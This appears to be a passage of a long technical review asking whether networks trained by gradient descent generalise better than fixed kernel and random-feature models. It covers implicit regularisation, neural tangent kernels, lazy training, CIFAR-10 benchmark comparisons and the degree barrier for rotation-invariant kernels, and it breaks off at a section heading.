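# Do networks trained by gradient descent generalise better than kernel and random-feature models?

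## The question: trained networks compared with fixed kernels and random features

A neural network is a function built in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the known answers (labels) for a set of examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how the error on the examples (the loss) would change with each weight, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A network generalises when it also predicts well on new inputs from the same source.

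A neural network's hidden layers, those between the input and the output, compute features, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of them. Training changes both the features and the weights in that sum. Kernel methods and random-feature models also predict with a weighted sum of nonlinear features, but the practitioner fixes those features before seeing any labels. Fitting such a model is a linear problem with a well-developed theory. The question is whether adjusting the features by gradient descent leads to better predictions, and if so, on what kinds of problem.

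### Fitting the data explains very little

Modern networks often have more weights than training examples. According to classical statistics, a model this flexible will memorise its examples and fail on new ones unless a penalty keeps it simple. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this flexibility by replacing every training label with a random one. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, a network with 1.6 million weights fitted the random labels perfectly. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it also fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

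The same architecture, algorithm and perfect training score can come with excellent test accuracy or with accuracy no better than chance. The number of functions the network can represent is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. Explicit regularisation (penalties on large weights, random masking of units, training on altered copies of the images) does not fully explain good test accuracy either. When Zhang and colleagues switched all of it off on ImageNet, test accuracy fell substantially, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but was still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

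An interpolating solution is a setting of the weights that fits every training example exactly, including any with wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights has such a solution for any labelling of n distinct points in d dimensions. Larger networks have many interpolating solutions, and some generalise terribly. For instance, one could train a network to fit the real labels on the training images and random labels on the test images. Ordinary training does not end up at such bad solutions.

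The puzzle also arises with kernel methods. The same paper reports that a kernel method applied to raw pixels, fitting CIFAR-10 exactly with no penalty, misclassified 46% of test images, while the paper's fully connected networks, also without penalties, misclassified 48% and 49%. When the images first passed through a convolutional network with 32,000 untrained random filters, the kernel method's error fell to 17%, or 15% with a small penalty. The best network trained without altered copies of the images had an error of 14%. These figures come from different parts of the paper rather than a controlled comparison, but they show why fixed features are worth comparing with trained networks.

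### One data point, two solutions

The smallest case with more than one interpolating solution has one training example and two weights. Suppose the input is x = (1, 2), the label is y = 5, and a linear model predicts w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights w = (1, 2) fit, since 1·1 + 2·2 = 5. So do w = (5, 0) and every other point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so the training data can't be used to choose between them. But at the new input (1, 0), w = (1, 2) predicts 1 and w = (5, 0) predicts 5.

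Suppose we run gradient descent from w = (0, 0) on the loss ½(w·x − y)². The gradient, (w·x − y)x, is a multiple of the input vector x = (1, 2). The weights start at zero, so they always have the form c·(1, 2). With a step size of 0.1, c goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and on towards 1. Gradient descent converges to (1, 2), although the loss contains no term that favours it over (5, 0).

The solution (1, 2) is also the shortest. Any other solution differs from it by a vector v, which must be at right angles to x to leave the prediction at x unchanged. The squared length of the other solution is therefore 5 + |v|², by Pythagoras. For (5, 0), the difference is (4, −2) and the squared length is 5 + 20 = 25. This is why (1, 2) is called the minimum-norm solution. A preference that comes from the training algorithm, with no penalty written into the loss, is called implicit regularisation.

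The argument is the same for n examples. Each gradient is a sum of the training inputs, weighted by the current errors, so weights that start at zero never leave the span of the inputs (the set of all their weighted sums). This also holds for stochastic gradient descent, which uses one or a few examples at each step. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in the span fits all the labels, and that point is the minimum-norm solution.

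But the solution gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. From (4, −2), which predicts 0 at the training input just as (0, 0) does, it goes to (5, 0). Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, state the general rule that gradient descent on a linear model reaches the interpolating solution closest to its starting point.

The solution with the smallest norm can still predict badly. If the true rule behind the example were y = 5x₁, the minimum-norm prediction at (1, 0) would be off by 4. Zhang and colleagues found that preprocessing the handwritten digit images in MNIST with wavelets raised the norm of the minimum-norm solution from about 220 to 390, while the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%. Minimising the norm singles out one solution for a given set of features, but it gives little guidance on which features to use, and networks and kernels differ in their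 choice of features.

### Kernels and random features

Because the minimum-norm weights lie in the span of the inputs, one can write them as w = Σ αᵢxᵢ. The prediction at a new input x becomes Σ αᵢ(xᵢ·x), and the inputs now enter only through inner products. Kernel regression replaces those inner products with another measure of similarity, k(x, x′), and predicts

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), where α = (K + λI)⁻¹y.

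Here K is the n × n matrix of similarities between training inputs, and λ is an optional penalty, called a ridge. If λ = 0 and K is invertible, the method interpolates. A common choice of k is the Gaussian kernel, which decays with the squared distance between two inputs. For k to be a kernel, every such matrix K must be positive semidefinite. Daniely, Frostig and colleagues (2017) recall in *Random Features for Compositional Kernels* that this condition is equivalent to k being an inner product φ(x)·φ(x′) of some list of features φ, possibly an infinite one. Kernel regression without a ridge is then the minimum-norm solution in those features. The labels affect only α, and we call any predictor of this type a "fixed-kernel method".

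The matrix K grows with the square of the number of examples, and for MNIST it took up 30 gigabytes. Rahimi and Recht's *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* uses less memory by mapping each input to a moderate number of random features whose inner products approximate the kernel, then fitting a linear model to them. Daniely and colleagues define a random feature as ψ(ω, x), where ω is drawn at random and the average of ψ(ω, x)ψ(ω, x′) over all draws equals k(x, x′). With q draws, the typical error in the approximate kernel shrinks like 1/√q.

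A network with one hidden layer becomes a random-feature model if one draws its hidden weights wⱼ at random, freezes them, and trains only the outer weights aⱼ in

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x),

where m is the number of hidden neurons and σ the nonlinear function. How closely does such a model track its kernel? Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*, answered this for Gaussian features. With no ridge and at least as many features as examples, the random-feature predictor, averaged over draws of the features, equals the kernel interpolant exactly. A single draw adds variance, which fades as the number of features grows. With a ridge, using finitely many features has nearly the same average effect as using the full kernel with a somewhat larger ridge. A well-supplied random-feature model is in effect its kernel plus a little sampling noise.

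Random-feature models can also be deep. Draw several hidden layers at random, freeze them all, and train the last layer only: this is the compositional random-feature model. As the layers widen, the inner products between their outputs settle to a compositional kernel, which one can calculate layer by layer. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, give the recursion for fully connected networks. Leaving out bias terms, it begins with Σ⁽¹⁾(x, x′) = x·x′/d and continues with

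Σ⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) = E[σ(u)σ(u′)],

where u and u′ are Gaussian variables whose variances and covariance come from Σ⁽ᴸ⁾. Daniely and colleagues compose kernels along more general graphs, including ones patterned on convolutional networks, and give a method for sampling the features. In *A Class of Random-Kernel Network Models* (2025), too, depth counts how often one kernel feeds into another and adds no trainable layers. Even so, depth of this kind lets the model approximate certain composite functions with fewer random features than a single layer would need. This matters for the comparison with networks. A trained deep network and a shallow kernel differ in depth as well as in training, and a deep random-feature model supplies the depth without the training.

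### The network's own kernel

Every network also comes with a kernel of its own. Write f(x; w) for its output and w₀ for its weights before training. For weights near w₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀),

with the gradient taken with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is still nonlinear in x, but it is linear in the displacement w − w₀. It is a linear model with one feature per weight, namely the corresponding entry of ∇f(x; w₀). The one-point example now applies almost word for word. Gradient descent starts at zero displacement, stays in the span of the features of the training inputs, and arrives at the interpolating solution that moves the weights least. That is kernel regression, fitted to whatever the initial output leaves unexplained, with the kernel

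Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀)·∇f(x′; w₀).

Jacot and colleagues named it the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. For a network with one hidden layer, outer weights fixed at +1 or −1 and a prefactor of 1/√m, it works out as

Θ(x, x′) = (x·x′) · (1/m) Σ σ′(wⱼ·x)σ′(wⱼ·x′).

For the ReLU, σ′ is 1 when a neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so the NTK is the inner product of the two inputs times the fraction of neurons active on both.

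A different derivation shows exactly where the approximation enters. Under gradient descent with very small steps on the squared error, the chain rule says that the prediction at any input x changes at the rate −Σ Θₜ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where Θₜ is the same kernel calculated at the current weights. This holds for any differentiable network, with no approximation. The network turns into a fixed-kernel method only if Θₜ stays where it started. Jacot and colleagues proved that it does in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, provided that one scales the weighted sums in each layer by one over the square root of its width. In that limit the kernel no longer depends on the random draw of the initial weights, only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the draw. Its recursion is

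Θ⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ = Θ⁽ᴸ⁾ · Σ̇⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ + Σ⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾,

where Σ̇ is the same expectation as Σ with σ′ in place of σ. The last term is the compositional random-feature kernel from before, which accounts for training the last layer. The product is what training the lower layers adds.

### When the weights barely move

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that wide networks can behave like kernel methods because of the scale of their output, not their width as such. Consider a model with a single weight, f = α(w² − 1), that starts at w = 1, where the output is 0, and has a target of 1. If α = 1, the weight must increase to 1.41, which raises the slope of w² by 41%. If α = 100, the weight must increase only to 1.005 and the slope changes by 0.5%, so a straight line approximates this model very well but the α = 1 model poorly.

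For a general model h and the squared error, Chizat and colleagues' criterion for this behaviour is that

‖h(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

be much smaller than 1. In words: the distance the output has to cover, times the curvature of the model, divided by its squared slope. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both curvature and slope by α, so the ratio falls like 1/α as long as the initial output stays bounded. They called the result lazy training. In the lazy regime the weights move so little that the network behaves like its NTK.

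The same ratio also depends on the network's width. For one hidden layer of m neurons with a prefactor α(m), and initial weights drawn so that the neurons' contributions average to zero, the ratio is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)). With α(m) = 1/√m, both terms go to zero as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. With α(m) = 1/m, the second term stays constant. The weights then move appreciably however wide the network is, and the kernel Θₜ changes with them. Theorists call this the mean-field regime. Larger initial weights can also make a network lazy.

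According to Bartlett and colleagues, a network with the 1/√m prefactor is wide enough if its number of hidden weights is much larger than n², where n is the number of training examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that means well over 2.5 billion weights. If the output is instead scaled up far enough and starts at zero, a constant multiple of n log n weights is enough. The constant depends on the nonlinear function, and they do not give its value.

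The opposite of lazy training is feature learning, in which the hidden layers change substantially in response to the data. The boundary between the two is somewhat blurred. Jacot and colleagues noted that in their limit each hidden neuron's activation changes by a vanishing amount, while the neurons' collective change remains significant. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) measured that collective change in the last hidden layer of very wide networks, found that it does not vanish, and argues that the binary distinction may be too simple. But the network's predictions in the limit are still those of a kernel fixed before training, so in a comparison of test errors such a network belongs with the kernels.

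Chizat and colleagues also measured how much worse networks generalise when training is lazy. In one experiment, a network with three hidden neurons labelled 100-dimensional inputs, and a network with 50 hidden neurons learned from 1,000 of these examples. The second network's test error rose with the scale of its initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model. On CIFAR-10, a widened version of the convolutional network VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%.

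Those gaps exaggerate the disadvantage of kernels, because a network's tangent kernel, as trained in this experiment, represented fixed-kernel methods poorly. The lazy networks fitted only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training sets because the linearised problem was badly conditioned, so the experiment did not test the kernel's interpolating solution. Chizat and colleagues also cite a random-feature model with 84.2% test accuracy, far above either lazy network.

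### Three comparisons in one question

Asking whether trained networks generalise better runs together three comparisons, and the answers need not agree.

The comparison is between a network and a fixed-kernel method on the same data, measured by either test error or sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given test error. The strength of the result depends heavily on which kernel is used. Outperforming every kernel that could have been chosen in advance is a much stronger result than outperforming the network's own NTK, which is only one kernel, and it requires a proof because no experiment can test them all.

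Another comparison keeps the network but replaces gradient descent with a different way of fitting the training data, such as guess and check, which means repeatedly drawing all the weights at random until a draw fits. If solutions found this way generalise as well as those found by gradient descent, then the architecture explains the generalisation. This could be true even where the network generalises better than every kernel.

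The remaining comparison is between a network trained until it fits all its training data and the same network stopped early. On ImageNet without explicit regularisation, Zhang and colleagues recorded 59.80% test accuracy at the end of training and 63.16% at the best point during training. On CIFAR-10 they saw no benefit from stopping early. The effect of early stopping is well understood for linear models. Gradient descent fits the kernel's leading principal components fastest, so stopping early leaves much of the rest unfitted and gives a test error close to that of ridge regression with a suitable λ. If the labels contain errors, the unfitted part includes much of the noise, so benign overfitting, in which a model fits noise without harm, is especially relevant to this comparison.

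### How Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin posed the problem

The survey by Bartlett and colleagues organised the field around two conjectures. The first is that finding weights that fit the data, though hard in general, becomes tractable once the network has sufficiently more weights than examples. The second is that, among the solutions that interpolate the training data, gradient methods favour ones that predict well. Specifically, Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that the fitted function is a sum f = f₀ + Δ, where f₀ is simple and classical theory explains why it predicts well. The spiky part Δ makes f fit the remaining training labels exactly, but is so small at typical new inputs that it hardly affects the test error.

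The survey supports this picture with theorems mainly for models that are linear in features chosen independently of the labels: kernel regression, random-feature models and networks in the lazy regime. In these models, f₀ is the projection of the fitted function onto the kernel's leading eigenfunctions. The survey therefore explains how fixed-kernel models can interpolate and still predict well, but it mostly leaves open how networks that learn features do so. It was not known whether a similar split exists when the features depend on the data, or which part of a trained network's function would then count as simple. How a network's nonlinearity interacts with gradient descent to select a solution was clear in only a handful of cases, and it was not known how much overparametrisation is necessary, even for simple networks. None of the results reviewed supported the claim that deeper networks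 are easier to train or generalise better, though the survey describes depth as likely to be crucial for expressing natural functions economically.

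## The view that fixed kernels account for most of the success

Theory can already explain how some fixed-kernel models fit every training example and still predict well. On one view, the same explanation covers most of what deep networks do. If a kernel chosen before training can fit noisy labels without predicting much worse, and comes within a few percentage points of a trained network's accuracy, then learned features can account for only those few points. The evidence comes from experiments in which ordinary kernels showed the same puzzling behaviour as networks, and from a series of benchmarks, mostly on CIFAR-10, in which kernels derived from network architectures came closer to the networks' accuracy over time.

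### Kernels also fit noise and generalise

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, trained kernel machines on six real datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), greyscale CIFAR-10 images, two speech datasets (TIMIT and HINT-S) and newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups). They used the Gaussian kernel, which decays with the squared distance between two inputs, and the Laplacian kernel, which decays with the distance itself. For each dataset, they solved directly for the minimum-norm interpolating solution, with no ridge penalty, and compared it with iterative training after 1 to 20 passes through the data.

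The interpolating solutions predicted about as well as those stopped early. With the Laplacian kernel, their test error was 1.57% on MNIST, 12.65% on HINT-S, 23.54% on SVHN, 33.95% on 20 Newsgroups, 36.51% on TIMIT and 48.75% on CIFAR-10. Stopping early lowered these errors by at most 0.07 percentage points. It helped a little more with the Gaussian kernel, lowering error by 2.6 points on 20 Newsgroups and by less than one point on the other datasets.

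Belkin and colleagues corrupted labels on purpose to test whether fitting every label is harmless only because these datasets contain few wrong ones. When a fraction ε of all labels, including the test labels, is replaced with random draws from k classes, no classifier can have an expected error below ε(k − 1)/k. For MNIST with 10% noise, this minimum is 9%. After fitting 15,000 digits, the Laplacian kernel had a test error of 2.39% without noise and 11.41% with it, about 2.4 points above the minimum both times. The Gaussian kernel's error rose from 2.07% to 12.16%. The error of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image and so also fits all the noise, rose from 4.60% to 21.21%. Even with 80% of the labels corrupted, the kernels did much better than chance.

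The optimisation process seemed to matter little to generalisation. ReLU networks need only about three times as many epochs to fit random labels as to fit the true ones. Laplacian kernels behaved similarly, needing 7 epochs for random labels and 4 for true ones on MNIST, and 21 and 8 on SVHN. Gaussian kernels needed 873 and 20 on MNIST, and 1,066 and 46 on SVHN. Yet the two kernels had similar test errors, with or without added noise. Belkin and colleagues concluded that generalisation depends on the structure of the kernel rather than on how easily an optimiser can fit the data.

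The norm of the solution doesn't explain the results either. Many classical guarantees for kernels weaken as the norm of the fitted function grows. For Gaussian kernels and noisy labels, Belkin and colleagues proved that a function has a norm of at least A·exp(B·n^(1/d)) if it classifies every training example correctly and a fixed share of them by a clear margin. Here n is the number of training examples, d is the input dimension, and A and B are constants. This bound grows very slowly in high dimensions, so the measured norms are better evidence. For the 60,000 MNIST images, with d = 784, n^(1/d) is 1.01. On synthetic data with two well-separated classes in 50 dimensions, corrupting 1% of the labels raised the measured norm more than tenfold, while the test error stayed close to the best possible.

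In these experiments, models with no feature learning also predicted well after fitting noise, so good predictions from a model that has fitted noise are not evidence of feature learning. The ability of such models to predict well after fitting noise may depend on high-dimensional inputs. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), a review, cites results that kernel interpolation cannot generalise if the input dimension stays fixed.

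But the experiments don't show that kernels predict as well as networks. The best MNIST error at the time was below 0.3%, against 1.24% for the Gaussian kernel, and both kernels misclassified about half of the CIFAR-10 test images. Belkin and colleagues suspected that fully connected networks are biased towards much the same solutions as kernels, while convolutional networks have strong additional biases suited to vision. Later benchmarks largely supported this.

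### The gap on CIFAR-10

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Its last layer can either give each position its own weights or use the average of each feature over the whole image. This averaging, called global average pooling, makes the prediction nearly independent of an object's position in the image. If such a network is infinitely wide, its tangent kernel compares images patch by patch, and the pooling carries over to the kernel.

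*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) gave the first practical algorithm for computing these kernels exactly. Arora, Du and colleagues compared each kernel, fitted without a ridge penalty, with a network of the same depth and 1,024 channels (filters per layer). They trained the networks on the squared error, without altered copies of the images, penalties on the weights or other common aids. With pooling, the best kernel had 11 layers and reached 77.43% accuracy, ten percentage points above the previous record for a comparable fixed kernel. The network of the same depth reached 82.92%, and the best network, with six layers, reached 83.75%.

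The gap between networks and kernels, about six points in the headline comparison, varied widely with depth and pooling. With three layers and pooling, the kernel scored 70.47% and the network 63.81%. Without pooling, kernels led by two to five points at depths of up to six layers, but at 21 layers the network's accuracy had risen sharply to 75.57%, while the kernel's had not improved and was more than 11 points lower, at 64.09%.

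Arora and colleagues also proved a version of Jacot and colleagues' result that holds for fully connected ReLU networks of finite width. The required width is an unspecified polynomial in the number of examples and a few other quantities, so experiments are needed to determine how much a network of ordinary width differs from its kernel.

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) tested three architectures on CIFAR-10: a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 neurons, and convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels, with and without pooling. They first trained each network with a small constant learning rate and no regularisation, to keep it comparable with its kernel, and then varied the training. For the kernels, they tuned the ridge penalty and tried both the NTK and the compositional kernel, which corresponds to training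 only the last layer.

In the plain setting, the kernels outperformed the networks by 11 points for the fully connected architecture and by 6 points for the convolutional architecture without pooling. With pooling, the network outperformed the kernel by 2.6 points. The compositional kernel usually did better than the NTK, so training the lower layers brought no consistent benefit in the infinitely wide limit.

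The kernel seems to outperform fully connected networks mostly because a finite network's predictions depend partly on its random initial weights, which adds error that an infinitely wide network doesn't have. When Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of 64 fully connected networks with different initial weights, accuracy rose from about 47% to 58%, matching the kernel. Averaging pooled convolutional networks raised their accuracy to between 84% and 85%, well above their kernel's 78% on the same images. Preprocessing the images with a tuned form of whitening, which reduces the correlations between pixels, raised that kernel's accuracy to 83.5%, within one or two points of a single network with the same preprocessing.

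### Ordinary training breaks the match

Practitioners rarely train networks in the plain way that makes them comparable with kernels. They use larger learning rates and add weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Lee and colleagues found that either can break the correspondence between a network and its kernel, even if the network is very wide.

Above a critical learning rate, gradient descent on the linearised network diverges. The real network can instead move to a region where the loss is less sharply curved and keep training, but its tangent kernel changes in the process. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas ridge regression with the tangent kernel in effect penalises their distance from their initial values, so the two penalties favour different solutions.

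The effect on accuracy depends on the architecture. For one version of the convolutional network without pooling, weight decay alone gave 61.3%. Adding early stopping raised this to 75.9%, and a large learning rate to 77.5%, more than ten points above the kernel that had beaten the plain network. The same combination took the fully connected network only to 55.4%, below its kernel's 58.6%. So a kernel that is more accurate than a plainly trained network may be less accurate than the same network with ordinary training, though the kernel remained more accurate for fully connected networks trained without altered images.

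Practitioners also train on altered copies of the images, which is called data augmentation. This takes a lot of computation for a kernel method because every copy adds a row and a column to the kernel matrix. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, spread the calculation over many machines and solved for the predictor iteratively. They expanded CIFAR-10 from 50,000 training images to a million using flips, crops and changes of colour and contrast. Their best kernel, derived from a ten-layer convolutional architecture called Myrtle that includes pooling, reached 91.2% accuracy, the highest published for a kernel method at the time. The finite Myrtle network, also trained with augmentation, had reached 96.0%.

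The table shows CIFAR-10 test accuracies (%) from Lee and colleagues and Adlam and colleagues. The plain columns give accuracies for the better kernel, without whitening, and for the network with the better of two weight scalings. The augmented columns come from different experiments with different sets of alterations, so small differences there mean little.

| Architecture | Kernel, plain | Network, plain | Kernel, augmented | Network, augmented and tuned |
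|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.6 | 47.8 | 64.1 | 69.4 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 66.8 | 60.7 | 81.3 | 85.6 |
| Convolutional, pooling | 78.0 | 80.6 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| Myrtle | – | – | 91.2 | 96.0 |

With augmentation and ordinary training, the network leads in every row. But the kernels do better on some of Adlam and colleagues' other image tests. One test uses CIFAR-5m, which consists of millions of synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. After fitting 1.6 million of these images, the Myrtle kernel classified 89.5% of new ones correctly, against 89.4% for a ResNet-18 network in earlier work. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, a Myrtle kernel reached 44.7% accuracy, while two networks trained without augmentation reached 43.1% and 45.4%. The kernels and networks have different architectures in both cases, so neither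 comparison isolates the effect of training the features.

On CIFAR-10, small trained networks now match the best of these kernels. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) reports test accuracies from 88.2% to 94.5% for ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer design, depending on its width. The version with about 270,000 weights reaches 91.6%.

### Proteins, molecules and superconductors

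Some of the best results for kernels come from outside vision. Adlam and colleagues used a kernel to predict how well mutated versions of a viral shell protein, of interest for gene therapy, would function. The benchmark splits the data into training and test sets in six ways and uses the rank correlation between predictions and measurements as the score. The kernel beat the best previously reported method on three of the splits, once by 0.64 to 0.48, and fell short by 0.03 to 0.05 on the other three.

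They also predicted the biological activity of molecules, using a kernel derived from graph networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. After training on 350,000 molecules, the kernel had an average precision of 0.265. Two comparable finite graph networks had scored 0.202 and 0.227, and the best method without additional data had scored 0.301. Researchers in these fields may know less about which architecture suits the data, and a kernel with few settings to tune was a strong competitor.

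A result from October 2026 looks much worse for fixed kernels. In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) used a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. Their network's average error was 2.11 K, compared with 21.7 K for kernel regression with the NTK from before training.

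However, the average transition temperature was 17.5 K, so a model that always predicted zero would have had an average error of only about 17.5 K. The kernel did worse than that, probably because it was badly scaled or badly fitted. Since the comparison includes no other fixed kernel, it is weak evidence about what fixed kernels can do on this problem.

When Kaplan and colleagues recalculated the NTK at the trained weights and used it for kernel regression, the error was 2.24 K, almost as low as the network's. This doesn't count as a success for fixed features, because training on the labels had already shaped that kernel. *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (2025) cites several experiments in which an after-training kernel predicted better than the network itself. Such results suggest that the kernel contains much of what a network has learned by the end of training, but they don't show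 that the initial kernel contained it.

### What a small gap shows

Whether the gap is small depends on how one measures it. On CIFAR-10, the best kernel classifies 95% as many test images correctly as the Myrtle network does, but it makes more than twice as many mistakes (8.8% against 4.0%). The gap grows from 4.8 percentage points to 10.4 on CIFAR-10.1, a test set of new images from the same ten classes, where the kernel scores 79.4% and the network 89.8%.

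Most of the kernels' progress came from better architectures. In the plain setting, going from the fully connected kernel to the pooled convolutional one added 19 points, far more than the remaining 2.6-point gap between kernel and network. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) found a similar pattern with NTKs on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, where deep hierarchical convolutional kernels predicted best and shallow ones worst. This supports a modest version of the view, that fixed features are enough for most of the accuracy on CIFAR-10 given a good architecture for images.

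But the architecture also encodes knowledge about the problem. Although the kernel is fixed before the algorithm sees the labels, researchers had settled on small filters and pooling after years of training networks on images. The data can also influence the choice of kernel more directly. An earlier Myrtle kernel reached 89.8% accuracy, but Lee and colleagues note that its designers had tuned it on the CIFAR-10 test set. A low error from such a kernel shows that good fixed features exist, but not that researchers could have found them without first training networks.

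Similar accuracy also doesn't mean that a network and a kernel reach it in the same way, though there is some evidence that they share inductive biases. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) studies kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and their inner product, such as the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels and the NTKs of fully connected networks. It predicts the test error of these kernels on real image datasets, at each sample size, from the covariance of the pixels and a breakdown of the target into polynomials.

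Karkada and colleagues then trained fully connected networks in the feature-learning regime and found that they learned the polynomials in the order that the kernel theory predicts. So part of a fixed-kernel theory can hold even after the features start to change. The matching order doesn't imply that the network needs as many examples as the kernel to learn each polynomial. The theory also doesn't cover the convolutional kernels that came closest to trained networks, because its kernels stay the same when the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way.

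There is also a theoretical argument for fixed kernels. According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, a suitably regularised kernel method can achieve the best possible worst-case error rate over a class of target functions, if the kernel suits the class. But the actual target may be much easier than the worst case, and a method that adapts to it can do better. Theorists have proved that for some targets, such as those that depend on only a few directions in the input, large classes of kernels need far more examples than a trained network. A small gap between kernels and trained networks on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't rule out a large gap on such problems.

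### The cost of exact kernels

The kernel matrix grows with the square of the number of examples, and the time needed to solve directly for the predictor grows with the cube. For CIFAR-10, Adlam and colleagues put the compute needed for the full matrix at under one GPU minute for a Gaussian kernel and around 300 GPU hours for the Myrtle kernel. Lee and colleagues needed about 1,200 GPU hours for a pooled convolutional kernel. At five million examples, the matrix takes up about 100 terabytes.

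With pooling, each entry also requires a comparison between every pair of positions in the two images, so the computation per entry grows with the square of the number of pixels. Going from CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixels to the 224 × 224 commonly used for ImageNet multiplies it by 7⁴, or 2,401. Lee and colleagues also found that rounding errors in standard 32-bit arithmetic begin to degrade the pooled kernels at around 10,000 examples. Some approximations need less computation, but on 1.6 million CIFAR-5m images all four that Adlam and colleagues tried were clearly less accurate than the full kernel.

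Trained networks need far less compute. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) also gives a method that reaches 96% in 46.3 seconds. By July 2026 the record for 94% was 1.98 seconds on the same type of GPU, according to the post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*.

Heavy computation doesn't make a kernel's predictions worse, so it isn't in itself an objection to the view. But it limits which datasets can be used to test the view, and those may be the ones that favour kernels. In *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025), the NTK performed about as well as a network on CIFAR-10 only up to about 10,000 examples. In *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025), which used two CIFAR-10 classes, fixed kernels beat kernels adapted to the data only within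 a narrow range of small sample sizes.

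## The view that gradient descent wins by learning features

The true function from CIFAR-10 images to their labels is unknown, so benchmarks can't show how large the advantage of learned features could be. Theorists therefore study artificial problems in which they choose the target function. In many of these, the label depends on a high-dimensional input only through one direction (a single-index model) or a few directions (a multi-index model). A fixed kernel has to cover every possible direction, while gradient descent can use the labels to turn the hidden weights towards the relevant ones. On some problems, gradient descent therefore needs fewer examples than a fixed kernel, by a factor that grows with the input dimension.

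### The degree barrier for kernels

If the inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions, any target function is a sum of uncorrelated parts: a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. A kernel is rotation-invariant if k(x, x′) stays the same when both inputs are rotated in the same way. The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels have this property, and so do the NTK and the compositional kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network.

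For such kernels, the number of examples n determines which parts of the target the model can learn. Ghorbani, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari proved this, and Bartlett and colleagues gave a more general version. If n is well above d^k but well below d^(k+1), kernel regression learns the parts of degree k and below almost perfectly and nothing of the rest. Its test error is the variance of the parts above degree k. This holds with no ridge penalty and with any sufficiently small one. The error therefore falls in steps as n grows, near n = d, d², d³ and so on.

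The same barrier applies to a random-feature model, but with n replaced by the smaller of n and the number of random features, so extra data cannot help a model that has too few features. The survey gives a similar theorem for the tangent features of a network with one hidden layer. Even with unlimited data, a linearised network with between d^k and d^(k+1) hidden weights can represent only the parts of the target function of degree k and below.

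The barrier follows from symmetry. Let the target be a purely cubic function of u·x, where u is an unknown unit vector. Rotating the inputs turns it into the same cubic along a different direction, and a rotation-invariant kernel has no reason to fit one better than another. Together, these cubics span a space of dimension

B(d, k) = (d − 2 + 2k)/(d − 2) · C(d − 3 + k, k) ≈ d^k/k!,

where k = 3 and C is the binomial coefficient. For d = 100, B is 171,600.

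Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of the n functions k(xᵢ, x). These functions do not depend on the labels, and they cover at most n of the 171,600 dimensions. Averaged over all directions u, even the best weighted sum can therefore explain at most n/171,600 of the target's variance, which is 5.8% with 10,000 examples. A rotation-invariant kernel does equally well for every u, averaged over training sets, so the limit applies to each direction separately. A kernel without this symmetry can do better for some directions, but only by doing worse for others, so the limit still applies to any fixed kernel when the direction is chosen at random.

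### What one gradient step does

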